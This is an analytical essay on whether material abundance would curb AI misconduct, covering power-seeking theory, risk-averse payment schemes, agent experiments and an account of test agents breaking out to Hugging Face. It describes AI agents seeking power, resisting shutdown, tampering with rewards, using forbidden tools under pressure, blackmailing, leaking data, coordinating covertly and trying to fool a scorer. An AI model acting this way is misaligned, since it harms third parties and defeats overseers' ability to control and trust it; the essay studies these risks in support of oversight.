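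People could still earn too little to live on even if the law protects their lives and property. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) argues that this could happen if AI can replace workers in every task. Comparative advantage determines who should do which task but not what they earn for it, as a commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* notes. AI workers are also easy to copy. A commenter on *What about the horses* estimates that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes. Firms could keep adding copies until an extra one earned little more than its running costs, and they would have no reason to pay a person more for the same output. Customers may still prefer human athletes, entertainers and companions, but *On comparative advantage and AGI* argues that no economic law guarantees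 enough of these jobs.

The economics writer Noah Smith is more hopeful. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he answers the fear that people will "become obsolete like horses" by arguing that computing power is limited, so firms will reserve AI for the work where it adds most and pay people well for the rest. This is reasonable as long as computing power stays scarce. In the example above, the person's contracts are valuable only because the system has better uses for the twentieth of an hour they save. If computing became so plentiful that another hour cost nothing, saving that time would have no value. Abundance would remove the scarcity that people's wages depended on, so people would need some other claim on the output, and institutions strong enough to enforce it.

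### Why most goals favour acquiring resources

In his reply, Yudkowsky assumes that a powerful system would seek more energy. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and Bostrom in 2012, that it probably would, whatever its final goal. More computers would help a system prove theorems, and land and money would help one plant forests. Neither will succeed if somebody switches it off. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

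Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised part of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an agent that moves among a finite number of states, each with some reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy maximises its reward. An agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future heads for the state, or loop of states, where that average is highest.

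Suppose an agent can remain forever in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6. In the other 18, the best policy avoids shutdown, even though nobody gave the agent a goal of surviving. With 1,000 such states, shutdown would be best in only one of every 1,000 assignments.

The main theorem generalises this example. Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run outcomes that the agent can reach. For most reward functions, the best outcome is at least as likely to lie in D as in D′, provided that

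- D contains a copy of D′, so that swapping pairs of states turns every outcome in D′ into an outcome in D
- the outcomes in D and D′ share no states with any other long-run outcome that could be uniquely best.

"Most" here means that, among all the ways of reassigning any reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many favour D as favour D′. The result also assumes that the agent knows exactly which state it is in and follows an optimal policy. Turner and Tadepalli later loosened some of these conditions in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Their results cover some agents that settle for any outcome above a set standard, since staying switched on usually leaves more of those outcomes available.

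Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over the goals it might have. If each state's reward is random between 0 and 1, an agent free to settle in any of n states has power n/(n + 1). Its power is 0.5 if shutdown is the only available state, 0.67 with two states and 0.999 with 999. Going from 999 states to a million adds less than 0.001. The average benefit of further options soon becomes tiny, which is consistent with the sunlight argument, but an optimal agent still takes that benefit when it loses nothing by doing so.

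Turner and colleagues conjecture that such an agent would take resources from people, but the theorem does not prove this. They say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would disempower others.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the theorem's reliance on counting states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a vast network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either this gives developers an easy way to make dangerous agents harmless, or the number of states is a poor guide to what an intelligent agent would do. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer, which seems right. The theorem is then weak evidence about real systems, but Omohundro's and Bostrom's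 informal argument survives, because a system with a goal in the outside world, such as obtaining forests, cannot achieve it inside Dreamland.

### Goals that can be satisfied

An AI system has the strongest reason to seek more resources when its goals have no limit. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) contrasts open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, with closed-ended ones, such as having fun tonight. A system that pursues only closed-ended goals has no reason to gather extreme amounts of power.

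Suppose an AI system already controls all the Sun's output except Earth's share. If its goal is to make as many bricks as possible, and its production rises in proportion to its energy, it would take Earth's sunlight too, because doing so would increase production by 4.5 parts in ten billion. If its goal is satiable, such as keeping one museum lit with a megawatt of power, more energy would add nothing, so it would have no use for Earth's share.

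But suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that people will one day switch off the museum's lights. The second system could then raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 100 per cent by removing people. Proportionally, that gain is about two million times what the brick-maker gets from the sunlight. A system with a satiable goal therefore has no motive to take energy but can still have a strong motive to take control. It would leave people alone if attacking them carried more than a 0.1 per cent risk of failure and shutdown, so people's safety would still depend on their ability to stop it.

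Yoshua Bengio and colleagues describe a similar danger in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). A system trained with rewards might come to pursue the reward itself and learn to tamper with the mechanism that delivers it. Supplying the reward takes few resources, but the system would need electricity and spare parts indefinitely, and it would expect people to shut it down if they discovered the tampering. It would therefore have reason to hide its intentions until it could secure its supplies by force.

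A system may also have several goals at once. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts a person's need for oxygen, which a roomful of air satisfies, with the wish to make the world better, which has no obvious end. A person who has both is never satisfied. Likewise, if 99 of a system's 100 goals can be satisfied, the system will use everything left over to pursue the remaining one.

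Commercial pressure could favour systems with unlimited goals. Yudkowsky argues that developers would regard a system that stopped early as a failure and build a harder-working one, and that a lazy system might itself build a tireless successor to save effort. He cites a test in which o1, an OpenAI model, had to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden text. The target computer had failed to start, so the model found a flaw in the surrounding test software, started a new copy of the target and had it print the text. Retrieving the text was a limited goal, so the episode is evidence of persistence, not of unlimited goals. Developers can sell a persistent system whose goals are all limited, but they would have to establish that a given system had no unlimited goals, including any it picked up by accident.

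### How little concern would be enough

Yudkowsky's argument in *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* applies to systems that do not care about people at all. One reader's reply accepts the argument for such systems, so the dispute is over whether complete indifference is likely.

Suppose a system values resources by their share of the Sun's output, and values people's survival as much as a share w of that output. If sparing people means giving up only the sunlight that reaches Earth, the system spares them whenever w is above 4.5 parts in ten billion, so a concern worth a billionth of the Sun's output would be enough. Language models learn from human writing, much of which treats people as important, so a concern this small seems quite plausible. This is the best case for the view that abundance would protect people, because abundance is what makes so little concern sufficient.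 If sparing people took a tenth of the system's resources, w would have to be above 0.1.

Still, a slight concern for people would protect them only if it were the right kind of concern. A system might value humanity only as a species worth preserving, and keep a few people as specimens. It might also have other slight preferences that count against people, such as a mild dislike of disorder, and a preference as strong as the concern would be enough to cancel it. And sparing people requires so small a sacrifice only if the system has already won control.

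No known test could detect a preference as weak as one part in a billion, or show that it would last as the system changed. The possibility that a system cares slightly about people therefore gives developers no basis for relaxing a constraint, though it offers some hope if oversight fails.

### Paying systems to cooperate

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose to rely on caution where concern is missing. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), they recommend that companies train AI systems to avoid gambling with resources and then pay them for their work. A misaligned system could spend its wages on its own aims, within limits, and would lose them if it rebelled and failed. They suggest aiming for the utility function

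u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw),

where w is the system's wealth in dollars and a measures its aversion to risk. Utility can never exceed 1, so owning the universe is worth barely more than owning a few hundred dollars when a is 0.01.

Let p be the chance that a rebellion succeeds and q the chance that people keep their promise to pay. If a system gets nothing when it rebels and fails, or when people break their promise, it prefers to cooperate when the payment is above

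−(1/a) ln(1 − p/q).

The table compares such a system, with a at 0.01, with a risk-neutral one, which values resources in direct proportion to their amount.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that people pay | Payment needed if risk-averse | Payment needed if risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | $23 | 20% of the universe |
| 50% | 90% | $82 | 56% of the universe |
| 50% | 51% | $394 | 98% of the universe |
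| 90% | 95% | $295 | 95% of the universe |
| 99% | 95% | no sum is enough | no sum is enough |

The $394 is a total value, equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day if the system discounts the future by 10 per cent a year. A system 10,000 times less averse to risk would need about $3.9 million, which a company might still afford for very valuable work. With this utility function, a system does not become more willing to gamble as it grows richer. Under many other kinds of risk aversion it would, which matters in a world of abundance.

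Too much risk aversion causes problems too. A very risk-averse system (one with a very high a) would choose a near-certain chance of stealing $10 over a 51 per cent chance of earning $394. Thornley and MacAskill also warn against making a system risk-averse if its only aim is to maximise human welfare, because it might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of an even worse fate. They prefer to combine risk aversion with obedience to instructions and rules.

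Nobody yet knows whether risk-aversion training would still work if a system had a real chance to take over the world. Developers can train a system on gambles of up to $1,000 and test it at $100,000, but they cannot safely offer it that chance. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained four models to fit it. These models were competitive with models trained directly on the kind of decision in the benchmark, and in two of the four, risk aversion carried over better to unfamiliar cases. The results are encouraging for a first attempt, but the tests were far removed from a choice about whether to rebel. In a discussion of *Risk averse AIs*, one of the proposal's authors says he is unsure whether training can make superintelligent systems reliably risk-averse. He is more hopeful about weaker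 systems, which could help with the research needed to align their successors.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a related proposal for systems with an easily satisfied desire that their developers did not intend. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* focuses on a system that mostly wants to help but cares too much about its scores, and so does careless safety research that only looks good. Developers could grant it the scores as long as they did not catch it doing anything dangerous. Redwood's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes giving a model such a desire on purpose. Training sometimes rewards a model for cheating, and the hope is that a harmless wish for high scores would absorb this pressure, as a spillway carries excess water safely past a dam.

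These arrangements work only with oversight. People keep p low by monitoring systems, setting traps for them and retaining the power to shut them down. If companies stopped doing so because the world had grown rich, p would rise towards 1, and the last row of the table would apply. The systems must also believe that people will pay, so q depends on whether outsiders can hold companies to their promises. Thornley and MacAskill suggest public commitments and charitable trusts to make those promises credible, and they also suggest vetting what the systems buy. Redwood's condition that payment stops after dangerous behaviour also requires somebody to watch for that behaviour.

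If the bargain worked, some forms of oversight could become less intrusive, because a misaligned system might accept money to reveal its real aims, leaving developers less to discover for themselves. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter objects that cautious systems would never attempt a failed rebellion that might alert the world to the danger. Paid confessions could provide the same warning without the damage, but developers would still have to check whether systems that confessed to nothing were hiding something.

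### Whether trained systems maximise anything

Most of these arguments assume that an AI system pursues its goals single-mindedly, which Thorstad doubts. He separates three claims that writers on the subject often conflate: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will therefore seek power, and that it will seek enough to disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law.

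He thinks that trained systems could acquire similar scruples. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that such models interpret instructions less literally than older thought experiments assumed. It is weaker evidence about how they behave, since a model can answer a question well and still behave badly during a long task, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

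Thorstad makes the same point about Turner's theorem. A person who would gladly help an old woman across the street could, on paper, have had the opposite values, but it isn't just luck that they don't, because upbringing made decent values far more likely. Training may do the same for an AI system. Turner and colleagues concede that developers usually try to specify good rewards, so the possible reward functions are not all equally likely. Turner has since criticised his first paper for assuming that a trained system aims at reward. Training uses reward to adjust a system, and the resulting system may pursue a different goal, or no very definite goal.

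If Thorstad is right, a takeover by a misaligned system is less likely than many researchers fear, and rules designed mainly to prevent one deserve less priority. But his optimism depends on how well a particular system has learned and what its developers trained it with, and both can change with the next model. He grants that misaligned goals are hard to detect, because the systems are complex and a misaligned one might have reason to deceive its examiners. Developers would have to test for a system's scruples before relying on them, as with Hart's angels.

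## Experiments with AI agents under scarcity and plenty

Researchers have begun to test how AI agents behave when they have too little of something and when they have enough. The agents are language models that choose actions in a game or operate software tools. In PropensityBench, a large experiment, the rate of misconduct without any pressure was about 40 per cent of the rate under pressure. In other experiments plenty almost eliminated misconduct, and in one it made misconduct easier.

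### Crowding and overuse

Early experiments borrowed their design from economists' work on shared fisheries and pastures. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a set of games in which agents share a resource that grows back unless they take too much. In one game, agents decide each month how many sheep to graze on a pasture with up to 100 hectares of grass. Each sheep eats one hectare, and the remaining grass then doubles, up to the limit. From a full pasture, the group can graze 50 sheep a month forever. If it grazes 60 a month, the grass grows back to only 80 hectares and then to 40, and in the third month the sheep eat all of it.

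A group that starts with a full pasture can therefore create scarcity by overusing it. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) suggests that agents may overuse the resource because they fail to predict the long-term consequences, and it uses a prompt that explains them. If that is the reason, a larger pasture would only delay the collapse.

Abundance can reduce crowding among AI agents. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven small language models repeatedly decide whether to use a shared resource that could serve between one and six of them at once. The agents saw how many had tried recently but did not know the capacity. Johnson ran 20 games of 500 rounds at each capacity. In the most elaborate version, where agents adapted to their results and formed groups, they overloaded the resource in 91.5 per cent of rounds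 when it could serve only one agent, and almost never when it could serve five or six.

The agents typically split into two opposing groups of three and one loner. A group of three overloads a resource that can serve two but not one that can serve four. If each agent had instead tried to use the resource at random, with a one in seven chance, they would have overloaded the smallest resource in only 26 per cent of rounds. With room for six and a six in seven chance, they would have overloaded it in 34 per cent. The agents therefore did worse than random choice under scarcity and better under plenty, although in the latter case they left some capacity unused. Compared with agents that adapted but formed no groups, however, grouping itself reduced overloads by about 12 percentage points when the resource could serve two, and increased them slightly when capacity was plentiful.

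Johnson's models are far smaller than today's chatbots, and his program formed the groups, so the result may not carry over to other agents. But larger models have not clearly done better. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) found that agents competing for a fixed capacity often did worse than coin flips, and that more capable agents caused more failures. According to Johnson, the models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

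*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) used much newer models: GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Nine agents each had one job to finish in the last round before a deadline. Server A could take six jobs and server B two. When the agents learned that A had recovered from a failure, those running on four of the five models sent nearly every job there and finished about six jobs instead of the possible eight. Gemini's agents favoured server B and finished fewer than five. Each result comes from 24 groups.

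Suppose n jobs are waiting, h rounds remain, and the servers can take a and b jobs per round. If every agent chooses A, the number of jobs lost unnecessarily is

min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha).

With nine jobs and one round, the loss is 8 − 6 = 2. With six jobs, or with nine jobs and two rounds, it is zero. Ezaki and colleagues tested these easier cases with Haiku and Luna, and the loss disappeared in every group even though the agents still crowded onto one server. Giving each agent a different random number also reduced the waste for Sol and Gemini, because the agents spread out more.

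These results support the resource-limit analogy for rules that share out capacity. A rule that assigns agents to servers is unnecessary once every job fits on either server. But none of these agents had broken a rule or tried to hurt anyone, so their behaviour is weak evidence about whether plenty prevents misconduct.

### Killing for energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents in a version of Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which agents gather food on a grid. The agents use energy at every step and die when they run out. They can eat, share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

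In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Standing still used one unit per step, so killing the other agent could extend survival by at most 20 steps. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50 per cent. One agent wrote to its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials.

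Masumori and Ikegami did not repeat this test with plenty of food, so it is unknown how much of the violence would have remained. The nearest comparison is a longer simulation with up to 60 agents, in which food kept growing back. One agent had 343 units of energy and ten food sources in view, according to its log. GPT-4o agents often shared but occasionally attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents also attacked. Regrowing food therefore did not end the violence, but the two settings differ in too many ways to tell how much it helped.

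The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the lack of food. When Masumori and Ikegami added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game," GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, their table shows a fall from 50 per cent to zero, but their text describes the opposite. They do not state the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six per model. If so, GPT-4o went from five attacks to one, and six trials are too few to measure the effect precisely.

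Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as evidence of a genuine survival instinct that models absorb from human writing. A simpler explanation is that the models were continuing a familiar story, in which starving characters turn on each other, and that mentioning a game led them to continue a different one. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Imitation would still be dangerous in an agent with real tools, but in that case changing the story might prevent more harm than providing more food.

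Some threats to survival have nothing to do with shortage. In another test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure. All but one of the models always complied when the path was safe. When the path crossed a deadly poison zone, GPT-4o and three other models complied in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still always complied. More food would not have made the poison safer, and abundance would not stop people from switching off a system inclined to keep itself running.

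### Forbidden tools, with and without pressure

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) measured misconduct in 12 models with and without pressure. They gave the models workplace tasks and two software tools for each task, one safe and one forbidden. The instructions stated the prohibition and described the harm the forbidden tool would do, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The safe tool always returned an error, so a model could finish only by using the forbidden one. Otherwise it could keep trying or give up.

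A model had up to 12 turns without pressure. It then received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, with up to 12 turns after each. Every test applied one of six kinds of pressure, such as a shortage of computing power or an approaching deadline. There were 5,874 tests, and the researchers ran the evaluation three times. On average, models used the forbidden tool in 18.6 per cent of tests without pressure and 46.9 per cent with it, so the rate without pressure was about 40 per cent of the rate with it.

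| Model | Misuse without pressure | Misuse under pressure | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 10% |
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 30% |
| o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 47% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 49% |
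| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 57% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 77% |

The share of misconduct that remains ranges from 5 to 77 per cent across models, so the average is a poor guide to any one model. The share also doesn't measure how safe a model is. A larger share of misconduct remained for Claude Sonnet 4 than for GPT-4o, but Claude Sonnet 4 broke the rule less often in both conditions.

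The design may understate how much misconduct would remain without pressure. The rate under pressure counts misuse at any point in up to 13 rounds, while the rate without pressure covers only one round. Even if pressure had no effect, a model with a steady 3 per cent chance of misuse per round would have a 33 per cent chance of misuse over 13 rounds. Adding twelve neutral messages to the test without pressure would have made the comparison fairer. However, Sehwag and colleagues find that some models committed more than 90 per cent of their misuse immediately after a pressure message, which suggests pressure had some effect.

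The design may also overstate how often models would use the forbidden tool in a world of abundance. The safe tool was broken even when the models were under no pressure, so they always lacked something they needed. If abundance meant that the safe tool worked, they would have much less reason to use the forbidden one.

Two other studies link shortage to misconduct. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten models chose harmful memes an average of 14.8 percentage points more often when their economic survival was at stake. Under this pressure, the most advanced models also mentioned the harm less often in their reasoning, so anyone monitoring that reasoning would get less warning as misconduct became more common.

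*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that agents in simulated trade had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned message when their stock was in the lowest quarter for that run. If such messages are rare, the rate at higher stock levels is about 63 per cent of the rate at low stock. When other AI models judged the messages, the odds ratio fell to between 1.10 and 1.36, which would put the rate at higher stock levels at 74 to 91 per cent of the low-stock rate, and the link was no longer statistically significant. The researchers did not assign stock levels at random, so other conditions in the game at those times may explain the difference.

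### Pressures that abundance would not remove

Abundance would relieve only some of the pressures in PropensityBench. The average rates of misuse were similar for all six:

- 49.0 per cent when the organisation was losing money
- 48.2 per cent when computing resources ran short
- 48.2 per cent when messages said that oversight and accountability were weakening
- 46.4 per cent when a deadline approached
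- 45.3 per cent when the agent faced restriction or replacement
- 42.8 per cent when success would bring more influence and authority.

Even if abundance removed money troubles and shortages of computing resources, the average for the other four would still be about 46 per cent. There was as much misuse after oversight weakened as after computing resources ran short. A company that stopped checking its agents because resources had become plentiful might therefore replace one cause of misconduct with an equally strong one.

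In some tests, Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warning about its consequences. For example, they changed one name from describing a forced increase in access rights to describing "direct" access to logs. Their figures imply that o4-mini used the forbidden tool in about 33 per cent of tests without pressure when the name sounded harmless. With the alarming name, it did so in 16 per cent of tests even under pressure. Renaming the tool also had a larger effect than pressure on o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. These models seem to have relied partly on alarming words to recognise harm, and giving them more resources would not correct that.

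Agents can also misbehave when their goals conflict with those of the organisation they work for. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which agents were given harmless business goals that later conflicted with the company's, for example because the company changed direction. In some cases, models from every developer tested blackmailed officials or leaked confidential material to competitors. The cause was a disagreement about what the company should do, similar to the disputes that Rawls expected to continue after scarcity ended.

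Agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) also fought over more than supplies. They live on a grid, eat, reproduce, take energy from one another and leave written notes that later agents can read. Three steps into one run, an agent announced that it was taking five more units of energy from a neighbour and "observing results". Much later, in another series of notes, some agents ordered everyone to report to a command post and threatened those who refused, while others wrote manifestos for freedom. Extra food would not have settled this dispute over who should give orders.

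### Shortages that exist only in words

The shortages in PropensityBench existed only in messages, so a model that read that its memory was almost gone had as much memory as before. The tests therefore measure how models respond to a description of scarcity, and nobody knows how closely that matches their response to a real shortage. An increase in resources also cannot improve agents' behaviour if they do not notice it. In one test by Ezaki and colleagues, a server had recovered but its status report still listed it as unavailable. When the instructions did not explain that the server could recover, agents did not use it in any of 1,152 decisions.

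Some models may also suspect that they are being tested. They might then behave better than they would in real use, which would make the measured rates too low, or they might treat the harm as fictional and break rules they would otherwise keep. GPT-4o attacked less when the prompt mentioned a game, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not, so there is no simple way to correct for this.

The age of the models is another weakness. PropensityBench tested models from 2025 and earlier, and its figures may not hold for those of late 2026. Sehwag and colleagues found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between a model's general ability and its behaviour under pressure, so greater ability alone is no reason to expect better behaviour. Researchers also keep using old models because they are cheap and familiar. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) ran GovSim with GPT-4.1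 and Llama 3.3, five times per condition.

None of these experiments gave a system a real chance to take control of its own supplies. An agent that stops stealing energy when its grid world has enough food may still seek control of a power station, so the results provide little evidence about the danger from a system far stronger than people.

### When spare resources make misconduct easier

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) varied a real constraint, the number of turns an agent had to finish its task, and measured how often agents did favours for other agents that bypassed the intended workflow. The rate was 86 per cent with 15 turns, 43 per cent with eight and zero with four, although agents with four turns still completed 98 per cent of their own tasks. When the researchers told agents with four turns to help where they could, the rate rose to 87 per cent, so four turns had been enough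 for them to help.

In this case, scarcity prevented the misconduct that plenty allowed. However, harm was about the same with eight turns as with 15, so the favours that disappeared first may have been mostly harmless.

Scarcity can have a similar focusing effect on ordinary work. *The Energy Society* (2026) halved the number of jobs available to agents that needed to earn energy. The larger models dropped out sooner on average, but three small ones lasted until the end. When the agents could cooperate, two of those three earned more energy per unit spent than before the cut. A shorter list of jobs may have made the good ones easier to find.

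Cheap computing power would let companies run their agents for longer and give them more turns per task. The turn limits that some companies now set to save money would disappear, along with any restraint they provided. Companies would have to replace them with explicit rules about whom an agent may help and what it may do with any time left after finishing a task, and check that agents followed those rules.

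## What AI systems in use show about misconduct and review

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of the agents had far more computing power than OpenAI's customers get, but they had no direct access to the internet, and many had impossible tasks. The case offers evidence from real systems on whether shortage causes misconduct, a question that researchers had mostly studied in games and simulated workplaces.

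### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data called a flag, and its instructions said it would pass only if it used one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and from the internet. It had switched off some of the safeguards that its products use, to measure the models' full abilities. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

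OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' records. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code in 41 parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

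The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how OpenAI would score the test. They worked out how to produce the flags without using the specified weakness within hours of setting up their message board. But they expected a second check, in which a scoring program would read the record of each agent's actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. They hoped to learn how to fool this program from Hugging Face's private files. OpenAI had never set up this check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

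METR used AI models to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or in records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60. The investigators did not check these classifications closely, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

Many agents wrote that the attack lay outside their task and carried on anyway. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

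### What the agents had and what they lacked

OpenAI gave the agents a range of budgets for reasoning, and some agents ran for days. Agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the message board. One of the main organisers, which took over from an agent whose budget was running low, sent other agents hundreds of assignments. Another agent reasoned that its budget was large enough for it to do exploratory research for others. Spare resources made misconduct easier, as in the experiment where agents with more turns did more unauthorised favours.

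Agents with little budget left also contributed. Organisers looked for them to run experiments that could ruin the attempt of whichever agent ran them, since they had less to lose. A shortage of computing power therefore played some part, but mostly because better-supplied agents made use of it.

Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, which sharply reduced activity and slowed the attack a day before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. METR does not know why they stopped, but suspects that an outside process ended them before they had used up their budgets.

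Above all, the agents lacked a legitimate way to succeed. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as any other task.

More computing power would not have helped an agent if the weakness it was told to exploit did not lead to the flag. OpenAI could have removed the faulty tasks or rewarded agents for reporting that a task was impossible. Either change might have prevented the attack, and neither would be easier in a richer society. But developers would not catch every faulty task. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and ordinary customers will also ask agents for things that can't be done.

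### Whether the restriction caused the violation

A critic of constraints could reply that OpenAI caused the misconduct by restricting the agents, and that they would have had no reason to break out if OpenAI had given them internet access and tasks they could finish.

There is some evidence that AI agents misbehave when they can't get what a task requires. In early May, an agent in training could not open the online files its task referred to because OpenAI had blocked its internet access, so it tried to get online by attacking a service it shared with other agents. OpenAI also found that agents were especially likely to probe their surroundings when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. Developers should therefore avoid restrictions that serve no purpose and repair tools that don't work.

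However, wider access did not stop agents from trespassing. A few days later, OpenAI ran another training experiment in which agents did have internet access, but one agent still could not get a file it needed. It left a note asking other agents to upload the file, and notes like this grew into an early message board. The next day, a second agent needed the same file. When its searches failed, its internet access let it keep looking where it had no permission to go, using a Hugging Face user's credential that was already exposed online.

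Another problem with the reply is that breaking a rule is different from doing harm. If OpenAI had allowed internet access, reaching the internet would have broken no rule, but entering Hugging Face's systems would still have harmed Hugging Face. The ban on using other people's credentials exists to prevent harm rather than to ration resources.

Training probably explains more of this behaviour than the restriction does. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, but the page it was using had no way to set one. The agent took full control of the computer to change the time, and OpenAI's training process rewarded it for finishing the task. OpenAI found that out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs that helped to produce the research model. The missing feature prompted the first search for a workaround, and the reward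 made later searches more likely. Cheaper computing power would allow longer training, which would reward such behaviour more often unless developers detected it.

### Failures of engineering

A sceptic could say the incident shows only careless engineering. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, after agents had overloaded a shared service, OpenAI found that they had also taken administrator control of it. The company repaired the weakness it had found and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these restarted tests.

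The details also make the agents' behaviour look less sinister. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was somewhat cautiously mapping out what it could do. METR found many attempts to deceive the automated scorer but little reasoning about how to deceive people.

OpenAI's follow-up tests also support the sceptic. In preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some conditions when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, in which AI models read agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. These are a company's claims about its own safeguards, tested against an attack it already understood,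 so they probably make the safeguards look somewhat better than they are.

Better engineering would probably have prevented this attack, but the measures OpenAI lacked were constraints and oversight, such as a properly sealed test environment, firm instructions to stay within bounds, and monitors that could summon someone to end the test. The sceptic's criticism is therefore of how OpenAI applied its constraints, and gives no reason to abandon them. Researchers also doubt that security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). If training keeps producing agents that look for a way out, those controls will have to stay ahead of the agents' growing skill.

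Abundance could also cancel the gain from safer behaviour. If agents had been 100 times less likely to join the July attack, about seven would have joined instead of 700. Those seven might have achieved little, since the attack depended on many agents sharing what they found. But if cheap computing power let a company run 100 times as many agents, the expected number joining would again be about 700.

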